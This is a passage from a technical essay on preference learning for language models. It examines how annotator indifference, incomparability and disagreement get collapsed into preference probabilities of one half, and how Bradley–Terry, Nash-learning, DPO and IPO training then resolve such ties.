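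Flanigan and Si simulated a harsher version in which the developer drops every undecided answer, whether indifferent or conflicted, and the algorithm doesn't account for the omissions. With both thresholds at 0.4 (so that indecision is more common than in the table), the weights were still off by a total of 0.34 after 100 questions. With forced answers from a simulated person who follows the Bradley–Terry model exactly, the total error was 0.16. Dropping undecided answers therefore isn't neutral, although the comparison favours forced choice because real annotators may well resolve their indecision in ways that don't fit the model.

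### A simulated annotator with only one value

*B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021), a benchmark for learning from preferences, uses the same two storage rules: equally preferred clips are labeled half and half, and incomparable clips are not recorded. Because human labels are slow to collect, the benchmark replaces the annotator with a program that looks up each clip's true reward, which required defining exactly when the program should give each answer.

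The program first checks whether both clips have a total reward below some threshold. If so, it skips the pair. This simulates a person who sees no desired behaviour in either clip and would like to mark them as incomparable. Otherwise, if the two totals are close, the program labels the clips equally good.

Neither rule has much to do with incomparability in the philosophers' sense. Two clips in which a robot lies on its back are comparable, and a person would normally say that they are equally bad. Flanigan and Si would class such a pair as indifference, because neither clip has anything to recommend it. If one clip shows a fast but unsteady walk and the other a slow, upright one, the program adds up the reward for each clip, finds the totals similar, and records a tie. Because it uses a single reward for everything, it can't represent a conflict between speed and steadiness. The skip rule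 would never apply to the two comments on the letter, because both are good.

Lee and colleagues report one result in favour of offering the extra answers. On a hard task in which a four-legged robot learns to walk, labels from a program that could declare ties, or from one that could skip, were more useful than perfect labels that always named a winner. Programs that gave wrong answers, for instance by flipping 10% of their labels, often led to poor performance. The result supports letting annotators say when a comparison has no useful answer, but it doesn't cover cases where their values conflict, because the benchmark includes none. *RIME* (2024) still uses the same rules for ties and skips in the simulated teachers that test its method for learning from noisy preferences.

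Recent descriptions of how annotators compare language model responses mostly mention two answers. Benavoli and colleagues (December 2025) say that annotators always have to choose one of the responses and cannot report that the two are incomparable. "Always" is too strong historically, since Christiano and colleagues offered four answers in 2017. Flanigan and Si (2026) make the more plausible claim that comparisons are often forced, though they are writing about preference learning in general. The image-generation method that Hu and colleagues published in 2026 also allows only two outcomes, since it labels one image in every pair "rejected". These descriptions don't establish which answers a particular dataset allowed, so anyone interpreting its labels has to check the instructions to annotators and whether the developers removed any pairs before release.

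### From labels to a learned one half

Training averages the labels for each pair. When every label names a winner, the cross-entropy loss is lowest when the predicted probability that A is preferred equals the share of labels that favour A. A tie counts as half a label for each response. The loss depends only on the number of labels for a pair and their average.

Ten labels average one half if all ten are ties, if each response gets five votes, or if each response gets three votes and the other four labels are ties. All three sets give the same loss whatever probability the model predicts, so training cannot distinguish them, although a person with the raw labels could. Indifference, conflict and noise, three of the six states from the first section, could each have produced any of these sets.

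In practice a pair often has only one label, and if annotators had to choose one of the two responses, that label is 0 or 1. A model can then learn to predict one half only from many different pairs that it treats alike. Suppose the data contain 1,000 comparisons between a blunt, thorough comment and a kind, short one, with a different applicant's letter in each comparison. In 500 of them the applicant is confident and everyone would prefer the blunt comment. In the other 500 the applicant is close to giving up and everyone would prefer the kind one. If nothing in the model's input distinguishes the confident applicants from the discouraged ones, the model minimizes its loss by predicting one half for all 1,000. It does so only because it lacks this information, even though every annotator had a firm preference.

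### One half with no data at all

A model can also return one half because it has no relevant data. In the simplest case, a Bradley–Terry model scores each response with a weighted sum of features. Suppose one feature is whether the response rhymes, and no training pair contains a rhyming response. The weight on rhyme then has no effect on how well the model fits the data. Developers commonly add a penalty on large weights (Christiano and colleagues used one), which drives this weight to zero. When the model later compares two responses that differ only in whether they rhyme, their scores are equal and the probability is exactly one half, even though nobody has said that they don't care about rhyme.

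Large neural networks are less predictable. They don't keep a separate weight for each feature, so a rhyming comment may get a high or low score because it resembles something else in the data, such as a greeting card, and the preference probability might be 0.9. Missing data can therefore produce either one half or a confident preference. Nor is one half a reliable sign of missing data, because any preference function must return it when comparing a response with an identical copy, however much data there is.

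Christiano and colleagues proposed a partial remedy in 2017. They trained several reward predictors on different random samples of the comparisons and asked people about the pairs on which the predictors disagreed most. Three predictors that return 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 have the same average as three that all return 0.5, but the disagreement in the first set suggests that more labels would help. Christiano and colleagues called the method a crude approximation, and in some of their tasks it did worse than choosing pairs at random.

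## What comparisons with a slightly improved option can and cannot reveal

A probability of one half for A and B does not show why the person with the letter has no preference between them, but her answers about other pairs might. She prefers A+, the copy of A with the employer's name spelt correctly, to A. If A and B were equally good, she should also prefer A+ to B. A preference function also assigns a value to A+ and B, so the function as a whole may capture a distinction that its value for A and B does not.

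### Two functions that agree about A and B

Each entry in the tables below is the probability that she picks the row's response over the column's. She picks A+ over A only nine times in ten because she sometimes overlooks the correction.

The equal table describes her if A and B are equally good:

| | A+ | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A+ | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| A | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

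The unranked table describes her if A and B are incomparable or on a par, and she picks at random when she has no preference:

| | A+ | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A+ | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| A | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The tables differ only in the comparison between A+ and B. In the equal table, A and B have identical rows, so her choices don't distinguish them. In the unranked table, their rows differ because she usually chooses A+ over A but not over B.

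The unranked table violates weak stochastic transitivity, which requires that if P(x over y) and P(y over z) are both at least one half, then P(x over z) is too. Here P(A over B) and P(B over A+) are both one half, so P(A over A+) should be at least one half, but it is 0.1. Every Bradley–Terry model satisfies the condition, because in such a model P(x over y) is at least one half exactly when x's score is at least as high as y's.

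A Bradley–Terry model fits the equal table exactly, with the same score for A and B and a lead of about 2.2 for A+. It cannot fit the unranked table. Suppose the developer has equally many comparisons of each pair. The best fit puts B's score halfway between the other two, about 0.58 above A and 0.58 below A+:

| Comparison | Unranked table | Bradley–Terry fit |
|---|---|---|
| A+ over A | 0.90 | 0.76 |
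| A+ over B | 0.50 | 0.64 |
| B over A | 0.50 | 0.64 |

The fitted model ranks A+ above B and B above A, although the data show no preference between B and either of them. It also underestimates the one preference in the data, which is for A+ over A. A developer who checked only the average loss could easily miss these errors, because the loss is 0.62 and the lowest possible for these data is about 0.57.

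A general preference model can store the unranked table exactly, and a policy trained on it can then differ from one trained on the equal table. But this requires data comparing A+ with B. If the training data include only the other two comparisons, the model has to estimate the third from similar pairs. A network that treats A+ as almost the same text as A may then return about one half for A+ over B even when the person thinks A and B are equal, so the model would contain the unranked pattern although nobody gave those answers.

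Even with good data, a violation of weak stochastic transitivity is an unreliable sign, because small changes in the probabilities can remove it. If she picks A+ over B 55% of the time and B over A 55% of the time, there is no violation, although her answers are still very different from the equal table. The size of the change in probability when A+ replaces A in the comparison with B is more informative. In a Bradley–Terry model, the odds of A+ over B equal the odds of A+ over A multiplied by the odds of A over B. If those odds are 9 to 1 and 45 to 55, the probability of A+ over B should be about 0.88, far from the 0.55 in her answers.

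### How economists separate indifference from indecisiveness

Economists have studied the same problem using the term "indecisiveness", which covers both incomparability and parity. In *Indifference or indecisiveness?* (2006), Eliaz and Ok reject the common view that the preferences revealed by someone's choices must be complete. They relax the standard consistency axiom for choices and argue that an observer may be able to tell indifference from indecisiveness.

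One method lets a person accept more than one option from a set. Suppose she accepts every option that no other option in the set beats. If she is offered A and B, she accepts both, whether they are equal or unranked. If the set also includes A+, a slightly improved version of A, she accepts only A+ when A and B are equal, because A+ beats both. When A and B are unranked, she accepts A+ and B and rejects A, because A+ beats A but not B.

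Gerasimou (2021) summarises the conditions for indifference and indecisiveness in *Towards Eliciting Weak or Incomplete Preferences in the Lab*. A person is indifferent between two options only if she accepts both or rejects both whenever both are available. She is indecisive between them only if she accepts the first and rejects the second from one set, but accepts the second from another set that also contains the first. The person with the unranked table meets the condition for indecisiveness because she accepts B and rejects A when A+ is available, but accepts A when A+ is not.

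Any third option can serve as A+, so an experimenter does not need to construct an improved copy, but the method depends on having a suitable one. If every other response on offer beats both A and B or loses to both, a person will treat A and B alike even if she cannot compare them. Gerasimou points out that this weakness is general, because any choices the method classes as indifference could also come from a person who is indecisive between all the options she does not strictly rank. *Regular preorders and behavioral indifference* (2016) makes a related point about Eliaz and Ok's assumption that options which compare in the same way with everything else are indifferent. If the only aim is to explain which options a person accepts, the assumption rules out no patterns of choice. It is therefore a convention for naming a pattern of choices, and the choices cannot confirm it.

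The number of options also matters. The person with the letter can reveal her indecisiveness with three responses. Under Eliaz and Ok's assumption, an experimenter needs at least four options to reveal both an indifferent pair and an indecisive pair in the same person, according to Gerasimou's count of the possible rankings.

### The same idea applied to frequencies

A preference function contains probabilities, not sets of acceptable options. Ok and Tserenjigmid (2022), in *Indifference, indecisiveness, experimentation, and stochastic choice*, extend the method to probabilities and ask which of three motives could have produced them:

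- Indifference: she has a complete ranking and picks only from the best options on offer, choosing each of them at least some of the time.
- Lack of strict preference: her ranking may have gaps, and she picks at least some of the time every option that nothing else on offer beats, and no others.
- Experimentation: she has a complete ranking and mostly picks the best option, but tries others occasionally, and lower-ranked ones no more often than higher-ranked ones.

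For the first two motives, one option is strictly better than another only if she picks it every time. Ok and Tserenjigmid give an example that matches the unranked table, except that the probability of 0.9 is 1. When all three options are on offer, she picks A+ half the time and B half the time. An incomplete ranking can explain these choices, but indifference within a complete ranking cannot, because she would have to be indifferent between B and A, and between B and A+, while strictly preferring A+ to A.

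If 0.9 replaces 1, no option wins every time, so by this definition she no longer has any strict preferences, and indifference among all three responses trivially explains the data. The same is true of any preference function whose values all lie strictly between 0 and 1, including every Bradley–Terry model. Ok and Tserenjigmid acknowledge this limitation. In another of their examples, someone picks one option 99% of the time, and their criterion for indifference still allows that she is indifferent, although they think a strict preference with occasional mistakes is more plausible. They describe all three criteria as necessary conditions, which means that failing one rules out a motive but passing it does not establish that motive.

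The criterion for experimentation is more useful here because it takes the sizes of the probabilities into account. A probability of one half implies indifference under this criterion. If she also picks A+ more often than A when she sees all three responses, the unranked table fails the criterion, because B would have to be equal to both A and A+ although she consistently favours A+ over A. The table therefore cannot come from a person who has a complete ranking and only occasionally tries a worse option.

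A developer could make the other criteria usable by counting any probability above, say, 0.85 as a strict preference. That would class both tables correctly, but the result would depend on the developer's choice of cut-off. If a person prefers A+ to A but misses the correction one time in five, their probability of choosing A+ would fall below 0.85.

### An experiment with several choices allowed

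Between 2019 and 2021, Gerasimou tried the method on 282 participants at the University of St Andrews, who made choices from 50 menus. Each menu offered two, three or four bundles from a total of six. Each bundle was a pair of £10 gift cards for places such as supermarkets, coffee shops and a bookshop. Participants could select as many bundles from a menu as they liked. Half had to select at least one, while the others could also click "I'm not choosing now".

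At the end, a computer randomly drew one menu for each participant to determine their reward. Anyone who had selected every bundle on it got one of them at random and the full cash payment of £2.40. Anyone who had selected only some of the bundles could pick one of those and keep the full payment, but switching to a bundle they had not selected reduced it to £1.20. Participants who had put off choosing had to choose then and got £2.10. So selecting every bundle cost an indifferent person nothing, but someone with a preference risked getting a worse bundle that way. Someone who could not decide could postpone the choice by giving up 30 pence.

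Letting people wait is a second way to separate the states. Suppose someone selects an option only if it is at least as good as everything else on the menu, and otherwise waits. She will sometimes select both of two options she is indifferent between, but if she cannot compare two options on the menu, she will never select either. Gerasimou regards this test as robust, because the person's waiting behavior changes if she is unable to compare two options rather than indifferent between them.

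For each of the 273 participants with usable data, Gerasimou searched for the ranking and decision rule that came closest to the participant's 50 choices. A fit counted as good if the distance was at most five wrong choices, with partly wrong choices counted as fractions. For simulated people who chose at random, the distance was never below about 14. The latest summary, *Eliciting and Distinguishing Between Weak and Incomplete Preferences* (Gerasimou, 2026), reports a good fit for around 55% of participants. The best fit was a complete ranking for 33% of all participants and an incomplete one for 22%.

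In the earlier paper, 23 of the 60 people in the second group were best described as selecting every option that no other option beat, and 16 of them showed the distinction that Eliaz and Ok proposed. The other 37 were best described as waiting when no option was at least as good as all the others, and 30 of them had both indifferent and incomparable pairs. This is fairly good evidence that an observer can recover both indifference and incomparability from some people's choices. But nearly half the participants fitted none of the models well.

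The classification was also unstable. Gerasimou compared each person's first 25 choices with their last 25. Among the 74 well-fitted participants who could wait, the same model fitted best in both halves and overall for only 15. Another 17 went from an incomplete ranking in the first half to a complete one in the second, while 8 went the other way. Gerasimou suggests that some people learned their preferences during the experiment. If so, part of what looked like incomparability early on was ignorance of their own preferences, and the method could not distinguish the two at the time.

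Other experiments give mixed support. In *Choice, deferral, and consistency*, Costa-Gomes, Cueva and colleagues let some people pay a small cost to put off a choice between real goods, and found that incomplete preferences explained their behaviour better than ordinary rational choice did. *Identifying choice correspondences*, which used four paid tasks and let participants reveal several acceptable options, reports that complete, transitive preferences could explain 40% of the observed choices and that allowing for incomplete preferences explained no more. Indifference, however, was widespread. The proportion of people with gaps in their rankings probably depends heavily on what they are choosing between, and gift cards and paid tasks are very different from comments on a letter.

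### Two groups that disagree about B

All these methods assume that the choices come from one person. Suppose the developer pools the answers of two equally large groups. Everyone in the first group ranks B above A+ and A+ above A, while everyone in the second ranks A+ above A and A above B. Both groups notice the corrected name nine times in ten, and nobody hesitates when comparing B with either version of A. Half the answers then favour B over A, half favour B over A+, and nine tenths favour A+ over A. These proportions match the unranked table, although every person has a complete ranking.

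Adding a menu with all three responses does not expose the mistake. Apart from lapses over the misspelt name, half the people pick B, half pick A+, and nobody picks A, just as a single indecisive person would. The explanation comes from Ok and Tserenjigmid, who work out when an incomplete ranking could account for choices that come from a collection of complete rankings, each with some probability. The incomplete ranking they recover puts one option above another only where every ranking in the collection does. For the two groups, it says only that A+ is better than A, because that is all everyone agrees on. Reading this ranking as one person's indecisiveness would mistake disagreement between the groups for a lack of preference.

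Some disagreements between people can be detected from their choices. Suppose C is a compromise between A and B, moderately thorough and moderately kind. Half the people rank A first, C second and B third, and the other half have the reverse order. Each response wins half of its comparisons with each of the others. When all three are offered together, nobody picks C, because it is nobody's favourite. A single person who could not rank any of the three, and who picked each unbeaten option some of the time, would sometimes pick C. An example in Ok and Tserenjigmid has this structure and fails their criterion for lack of strict preference.

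A more direct remedy is to ask the same person to choose between A and B and also between A+ and B. In the two groups, anyone who picks A over B also picks A+ over B, so everyone's two answers match. If people toss a coin each time, their answers match only half the time. If a share q of the population toss coins and the rest have firm views for or against B, the match rate is 1 − q/2. A match rate of 75% would suggest that half the people have no preference.

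Mismatched answers also help distinguish a ranking from coin tosses. Somebody who ranks B between A and A+ will pick B over A and A+ over B, but never A over B and B over A+. Someone who tosses a coin will give both kinds of mismatch equally often. A developer can run this check only if the dataset records which annotator gave each answer and if annotators saw related pairs. The check also fails for people who settle every hard choice by habit, because their two answers match as well.

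### Differences too small to notice

A person may have a complete ranking but not notice small differences in it. The mathematical psychologist R. Duncan Luce described such preferences, called semiorders, in 1956. Each option has a value, and she prefers one option to another only if its value is higher by more than some threshold. Suppose the threshold is 1 and the values are 0 for A, 0.6 for B and 1.2 for A+. She notices that A+ is better than A. The other two differences are both 0.6, so she notices neither and might choose by tossing a coin. Her choice probabilities then match the unranked table, apart from lapses, even though B is better than A and worse than A+.

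Ok and Tserenjigmid study a version in which the person first discards any option whose score is too far below the best one on offer, then picks among the rest in proportion to their scores. In one example, the scores are 2, 3 and 4, and the person discards anything below two thirds of the best score. If these are the scores of A, B and A+, she always picks A+ over A, but picks A+ over B only 57% of the time and B over A 60% of the time. By their results, two rankings fit these frequencies equally well. In the first, which is incomplete, A+ is better than A, and B is not ranked against either. In the second, which is complete, A+ is first, B second and A last, but she occasionally experiments with a lower-ranked option.

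More improvements can help. Suppose A++ improves on A+ by enough for her to notice, perhaps by also correcting the closing date for applications. If one threshold applies to every comparison, she must notice that A++ is better than B:

1. She does not notice a difference between A and B, so B is at most one threshold above A.
2. She notices that A+ is better than A, so A+ is more than one threshold above A, and therefore above B.
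3. She notices that A++ is better than A+, so A++ is more than one threshold above A+, and therefore more than one threshold above B.

If she still has no preference between A++ and B, a single threshold cannot explain her answers. In the sorbet example, Chang advises trying a larger improvement. This test makes that advice more precise, because under a single threshold two noticeable improvements in a row must be enough to produce a preference.

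A single threshold is a strong assumption, though, because two versions of the same text are easier to compare than a blunt critique and a kind note. If the threshold for comparisons with B were five times as large as the threshold for comparisons between versions of A, it could take ten noticeable improvements to produce a clear preference. A defender of complete rankings can always suppose a larger threshold, but this explanation becomes less attractive as more improvements fail to produce a preference, because each one adds to the difference in value that the chooser is supposedly missing.

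### Noise and the cost of measuring one half

Random error causes a similar difficulty. She may prefer A+ to B, but make so many mistakes in comparing them that she picks A+ only 52% of the time. To detect a true probability p that differs from one half, with a two-sided test at the 5% level and an 80% chance of success (the test's power), the number of independent comparisons needed is roughly

$$n \approx \left(\frac{1.96 \times 0.5 + 0.84\sqrt{p(1-p)}}{p - 0.5}\right)^2.$$

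| True P(A+ over B) | Comparisons needed to tell it from 0.50 |
|---|---|
| 0.90 | about 10 |
| 0.60 | about 190 |
| 0.55 | about 780 |
| 0.52 | about 4,900 |
| 0.51 | about 19,600 |

A hundred comparisons can be enough to rule out the equal table, which predicts that A+ beats B with probability 0.9. If A+ wins 52 of them, we can rule out 0.9, but 0.50 and 0.55 both remain plausible. Even after 4,900 comparisons, failing to find a difference from one half would not prove that the probability is exactly one half.

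If errors are equally common in every comparison, it doesn't matter whether the value for A+ over B is 0.50 or 0.52, because a preference as strong as her preference for A+ over A would give 0.9. The difference can matter if comparisons with B are much noisier. Suppose A and B have equal scores and A+ leads both by 2.2, which gives 0.9 against A in the Bradley–Terry formula. For the same lead to give only 0.52 against B, the noise in that comparison would have to be about 27 times as large, which seems extreme for a person who reads both responses carefully. Noise five times as large is easier to believe, but it would give about 0.61, and a developer could distinguish that from one half with fewer than 200 comparisons. A value very close to one half is therefore some evidence against ordinary noise, as long as she reliably notices the improvement.

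No annotator will compare the same two responses 4,900 times, and her answers would not be independent if she did, because she would remember the earlier ones. The developer has to collect the answers from many people or from many similar pairs. Pooling answers from different people makes disagreement between them a possible explanation again, unless each person answers both questions about B. Pooling similar pairs can also produce one half by averaging, as it did with the confident and the discouraged applicants.

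### Parity, incomparability and the chain of worse responses

Suppose one person answered every question, large improvements still did not settle the choice, and noise is an unlikely explanation. The unranked table then supports the claim that A and B are not equally good, but it does not help decide whether they are incomparable or on a par. On both views, neither response is better, A+ is better than A, and A+ is not better than B. The conditions that Eliaz and Ok and their successors use depend only on which options are better than which others, so replacing "on a par" with "incomparable" for every pair would leave all the predictions about choices the same. More responses or larger menus would not help distinguish the two views.

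Chang's argument for comparability uses a chain of ever worse options, which might serve as a further test. A developer could write twenty versions of A, each with one more piece of bad advice than the last, and have the person compare each with B. The person would presumably choose A over B about half the time at the start of the chain and almost never at the end.

These results would support only Chang's starting point, that the last version is worse than B. A defender of incomparability can accept that too, and expects the same pattern of choices, with A chosen about half the time near the top of the chain and less often further down. The two sides disagree about whether a small change can make comparable options incomparable, and choices between B and versions of A provide no evidence about this. The experiment could count against Chang's starting point if the person still had no preference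 between B and a page of entirely wrong advice, but that is hard to imagine for comments on a letter.

The chain might reveal a little more about vagueness. If "better comment" is vague, as Broome thinks, and the person picked one of its acceptable meanings at random each time, P would rise slightly with every improvement to A. If she tossed a coin whenever neither response was definitely better, P would stay flat over a range and then change sharply. But correcting a single name might raise P from 0.50 to 0.52, which again takes thousands of comparisons to detect, and ordinary noise can turn a flat stretch with sharp edges into a gentle slope.

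To distinguish parity from incomparability, a developer would have to ask something other than which response is better. The developer could ask, for instance, whether A and B are roughly comparable in quality as comments on this letter, or whether the person sees no sense in comparing them overall. Her answer would be an opinion about the relation, so it could be mistaken, and a preference function could not represent it.

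## What training does with a pair at one half

A developer uses the preference function to train a chatbot. The chatbot has to answer when somebody asks for comments on a letter, so training has to determine how often it gives A and how often it gives B, even if the function returns one half for the pair.

### The Nash objective and the penalty

A policy is the model described by its probabilities of giving each response. To compare two policies, we draw a response from each and take the preference probability for that pair. The average over many draws is P(π over π′), the rate at which policy π beats policy π′. Nash learning looks for the policy

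$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi}\,\min_{\pi'}\; P(\pi \text{ over } \pi').$$

For each candidate policy π, we find the opponent that does best against it, then choose the candidate whose worst score is highest. A policy always scores one half against a copy of itself, so no candidate can guarantee more. A theorem of John von Neumann's implies that some policy guarantees one half. When both players use that policy, neither can gain by switching, which makes this a Nash equilibrium.

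In practice developers add a penalty for leaving the reference policy μ, the model from which training starts. Munos and colleagues define the penalised game as

$$P_\tau(\pi \text{ over } \pi') = P(\pi \text{ over } \pi') - \tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi,\mu) + \tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi',\mu).$$

The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL(π, μ), is the average of log(π(y)/μ(y)) over responses y drawn from π. It is zero if π and the reference policy μ are the same, and it grows as they differ more. Training penalizes this divergence with weight τ. The penalty is useful because the preference function is usually more accurate on responses like those the reference policy gives, and because the developer may already know that the reference policy is safe.

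Munos and colleagues prove that the penalised game has exactly one equilibrium. Zhou and colleagues give the equation that it satisfies, which can be written as

$$\pi(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\mu(y)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{P(y \text{ over } \pi)}{\tau}\right),$$

where P(y over π) is the probability that y beats a response drawn from the trained policy, and Z makes the probabilities sum to one. The policy appears on both sides, so this is a fixed-point equation. For the small examples below, one can solve it by guessing a policy, computing the right-hand side, and repeating until the numbers stop changing.

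### Two responses at one half

Suppose A and B are the only responses and the reference policy gives A 80% of the time and B 20%. If P(A over B) is one half, each response beats any mix of the two half the time. The exponential factor is the same for both and cancels, so the trained policy also gives A 80% of the time.

This holds for any positive τ and whatever the reason for the one half, so in each case the starting model determines how often people get the blunt critique. With no penalty, every mix of A and B is an equilibrium.

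The same thing can be seen in the individual training steps. Munos and colleagues draw a response y from the current policy and y′ from an opponent, then change the model's parameters in the direction

$$\nabla \log \pi(y)\,\left(P(y \text{ over } y') - \tfrac{1}{2} - \tau \log\frac{\pi(y)}{\mu(y)}\right).$$

The first factor is the direction that makes y more likely, and the bracket determines how far to move and whether to move forwards or backwards. Subtracting one half makes the steps less erratic without changing the average step. At P = 1/2, the preference term is zero and only the penalty is left.

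If earlier training has moved the policy to 60% A and 40% B, the bracket is about +0.29τ for A and −0.69τ for B, so the steps move the policy back towards the reference. In the exact version of the algorithm, each step replaces the policy's log odds of A against B with a weighted average of their current value and the reference's. If the reference has a weight of 0.1, the odds go from 1.5 to about 1.65 in one step, and the gap in log odds between the policy and the reference shrinks by nine tenths after 22 steps.

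Some methods replace the probability with a single yes-or-no answer per pair. *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Tiapkin, Calandriello and colleagues, 2025) analyses one in which each answer contributes plus or minus one half. For a tied pair these contributions cancel on average, but each step still moves the policy, and the variance of a yes-or-no answer is highest at one half. Zhou and colleagues' error bound for their own algorithm includes a noise term inversely proportional to the square of the penalty weight. A developer who weakens the penalty to give preferences more influence may therefore also increase the effect of noise.

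Small errors in P have a similar effect. If the learned value of P(B over A) is 1/2 + d, the fixed-point equation gives

$$\frac{\pi(B)}{\pi(A)} = \frac{\mu(B)}{\mu(A)}\,e^{d/\tau}.$$

If d = 0.01, the share of B rises from 20% to only 22% with τ = 0.1, but to 40% with τ = 0.01 and above 99.9% with τ = 0.001. A lead this small takes thousands of comparisons to detect, so a developer would rarely know whether it was real. The reference policy breaks the tie when the penalty is strong, but an estimation error can break it when the penalty is very weak.

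### Half labels and dropped pairs in score-based training

Many developers train on the scores r of a Bradley–Terry reward model. The best policy under a penalty of weight β is then

$$\pi(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\mu(y)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(y)}{\beta}\right).$$

Suppose a tie label puts half its weight on each response. Write Δ for r(A) − r(B) and σ for the Bradley–Terry curve that turns a score difference into a probability. The loss for the pair is

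$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\log\sigma(\Delta) - \tfrac{1}{2}\log\sigma(-\Delta),$$

and its slope is σ(Δ) − 1/2. The slope is zero only at Δ = 0, so the half label pulls the two scores together. Equal scores leave the odds of the reference policy unchanged, and the trained policy gives A 80% of the time once again.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model. It uses the formula for the best policy to write the score difference in terms of the policy itself:

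$$\Delta = \beta\left(\log\frac{\pi(A)}{\mu(A)} - \log\frac{\pi(B)}{\mu(B)}\right).$$

The bracket is the margin of A over B relative to the reference. A label of one half pulls this margin to zero. At zero, the probabilities of A and B have changed from the reference by the same factor, but they need not be equal.

Identity preference optimization (IPO) uses a squared loss on the same margin. Tiapkin and colleagues show that its online version, which samples responses from the policy being trained, takes the same steps as the self-play method above, apart from scaling and clipping. The average step is zero when β times the margin equals P − 1/2, so P = 1/2 again gives a margin of zero.

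DPO and IPO differ more when the label is wrong. Suppose an annotator has no preference but always picks the longer response, which is A. Under DPO, the loss for that pair keeps falling as the margin grows, so the policy can keep moving towards producing only A. IPO's loss is lowest at a margin of 0.5/β. With β = 0.1 that margin is 5, which multiplies the odds of A by about 148 and raises its share from 80% to 99.8%. This limit gives some protection against extreme policies, but it is far too high to preserve the annotator's lack of preference.

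If the developer drops the pair, it adds nothing to the loss, so other data determine the score margin between A and B. A score lead of 0.2 for A corresponds to a preference probability of only 0.55. With β = 0.1, that lead multiplies the odds of A over B by about 7.4, raising A's share from 80% to 97%. A lead of 0.2 for B cuts A's share to 35%. Under the storage rules of Christiano and colleagues, equal responses (half labels) would stay near 80 to 20, while incomparable ones (dropped pairs) could end up at almost any ratio.

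Dropping incomparable pairs still has an advantage. If A and A+ both get half labels against B, those labels pull the scores of A and A+ towards each other, although the person clearly prefers A+. This is why the Bradley–Terry fit in the previous section underestimated her preference for A+ over A. Without the two half-labelled pairs, the fit could match that preference exactly, but it would have no information about B.

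Training does not always return a policy to the reference when the best-fitting scores are equal. In *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025) trained small language models to name a favourite colour, using 2,048 simulated comparisons from three equal groups whose preferences formed a cycle. The best-fitting Bradley–Terry scores for red, green and blue would therefore be equal, but the score-based policy ended up naming green with probability one. Maura-Rivero and colleagues had predicted this sort of outcome because random variation in training tends to give one option a slightly higher score, and they note that a substantial penalty would counteract it. A policy trained with a Nash-type method named each colour about a third of the time.

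### The game with three responses

Nash learning can do better than this if it has the comparison between A+ and B, which is the only comparison that differs between the previous section's two tables. A+ beats B nine times in ten in the equal table and half the time in the unranked one.

With the unranked table and no penalty, a policy that gives A with probability q has a 0.5 − 0.4q chance of beating an opponent that always gives A+, so that opponent wins more than half the time whenever q is above zero. A policy that never gives A scores one half against A+ and against B, and at least one half against A. The equilibria are therefore A+ alone, B alone, and every mix of the two. This matches the rule that a person may choose any option that no other available option beats.

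With the equal table, a policy that gives A+ with probability p scores 0.1 + 0.4p against an opponent that always gives A+. This reaches one half only when p is 1, so the only equilibrium is to always give A+. The two tables have the same entry for the pair A and B, but they lead to different policies.

The penalty makes these results less extreme because it keeps some probability on every response the reference policy can give. The following table shows the trained policy, calculated from the fixed-point equation, for τ = 0.1 and three reference policies. Each cell lists the probabilities of A+, A and B in that order.

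| Reference policy | Trained on the equal table | Trained on the unranked table |
|---|---|---|
| 0.333, 0.333, 0.333 | 0.965, 0.018, 0.018 | 0.523, 0.052, 0.424 |
| 0.10, 0.10, 0.80 | 0.858, 0.016, 0.126 | 0.129, 0.061, 0.811 |
| 0.45, 0.45, 0.10 | 0.978, 0.018, 0.004 | 0.811, 0.028, 0.161 |

With a uniform reference, the policy trained on the unranked table rarely gives A and often gives each of the other two. We can check A's share by hand. A beats the trained policy with probability 0.5 − 0.4 × 0.523 = 0.291, and B beats it with probability 0.5. Dividing the difference of −0.209 by 0.1 and exponentiating gives about 0.123, and multiplying that by B's share gives A's share, 0.052.

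Score-based training handles the same data much worse. In the previous section's Bradley–Terry fit, A+ scores about 0.58 higher than B. With a uniform reference and β = 0.1, the resulting policy gives A+ 99.7% of the time and B 0.3%, although the person never preferred A+ to B. The comparison is a little unfair, because near one half a score difference is about four times the corresponding difference in probability. But even with β raised to 0.4 to compensate, the policy gives A+ 77% of the time and B 18%.

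The Nash result is not perfectly neutral either. With a uniform reference, A+ gets probability 0.523 and B only 0.424, because A+ scores well against A and the penalty keeps some probability on A. Adding more bad responses widens the gap. If the developer adds nine more copies of A and keeps the reference uniform over all twelve responses, the trained policy gives A+ 55% of the time and B 21%, even though the preference between A+ and B is unchanged and the reference policy still gives them equal probability. As the penalty weakens, A's probability goes to zero and the ratio of A+ to B approaches their ratio in the reference policy.

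### Respecting a missing preference without reporting it

The three-response game counts in favour of general preference models. If the function has learned the unranked table correctly, Nash learning can avoid the clearly worse response and leave both unbeaten responses available, without anyone having to label the incomparable pairs.

But the trained policy's responses do not show that the person had no preference. Someone who asks for comments on a letter just gets A+ or B. Even a developer who sampled thousands of responses could not infer the lack of preference from the frequencies alone. In the table above, a policy that gives A+ 81% of the time comes from unranked responses and one that gives it 86% of the time comes from equal ones. Their reference policies also differ, which hides the difference between the two underlying tables.

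Training also conflates disagreement between people with one person's inability to rank the options. The previous section described two groups whose pooled answers match the unranked table. Training on those answers produces the same policy as training on the answers of one person who cannot rank B against either version of A.

The reference policy breaks the tie, and whether that matters depends on the reason for the tie. If A+ and B are on a par, either is a sensible answer to a single request (repeated swaps between options raise a separate problem), and keeping the starting model's habits is a cautious way to choose. Keeping those habits is much harder to defend when the one half comes from missing information, as with the confident and discouraged applicants whom the model could not tell apart. If the reference policy favors the blunt comment 80 to 20, four out of five discouraged applicants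 would get it when they needed the kind one, and the pair's value of one half would not correct this.

### What the theory guarantees when pairs tie

Maura-Rivero and colleagues deal with ties most directly. They connect Nash learning with maximal lotteries, a voting rule that returns a lottery, or a set of probabilities over the options. The margin for each pair of options is the number of people who prefer the first minus the number who prefer the second, and the rule selects a lottery that no other lottery beats on this margin. They prove that a Nash objective yields a maximal lottery if each indifferent person counts as half a win for each option. The same is true if indifferent people have to choose and pick each option equally often.

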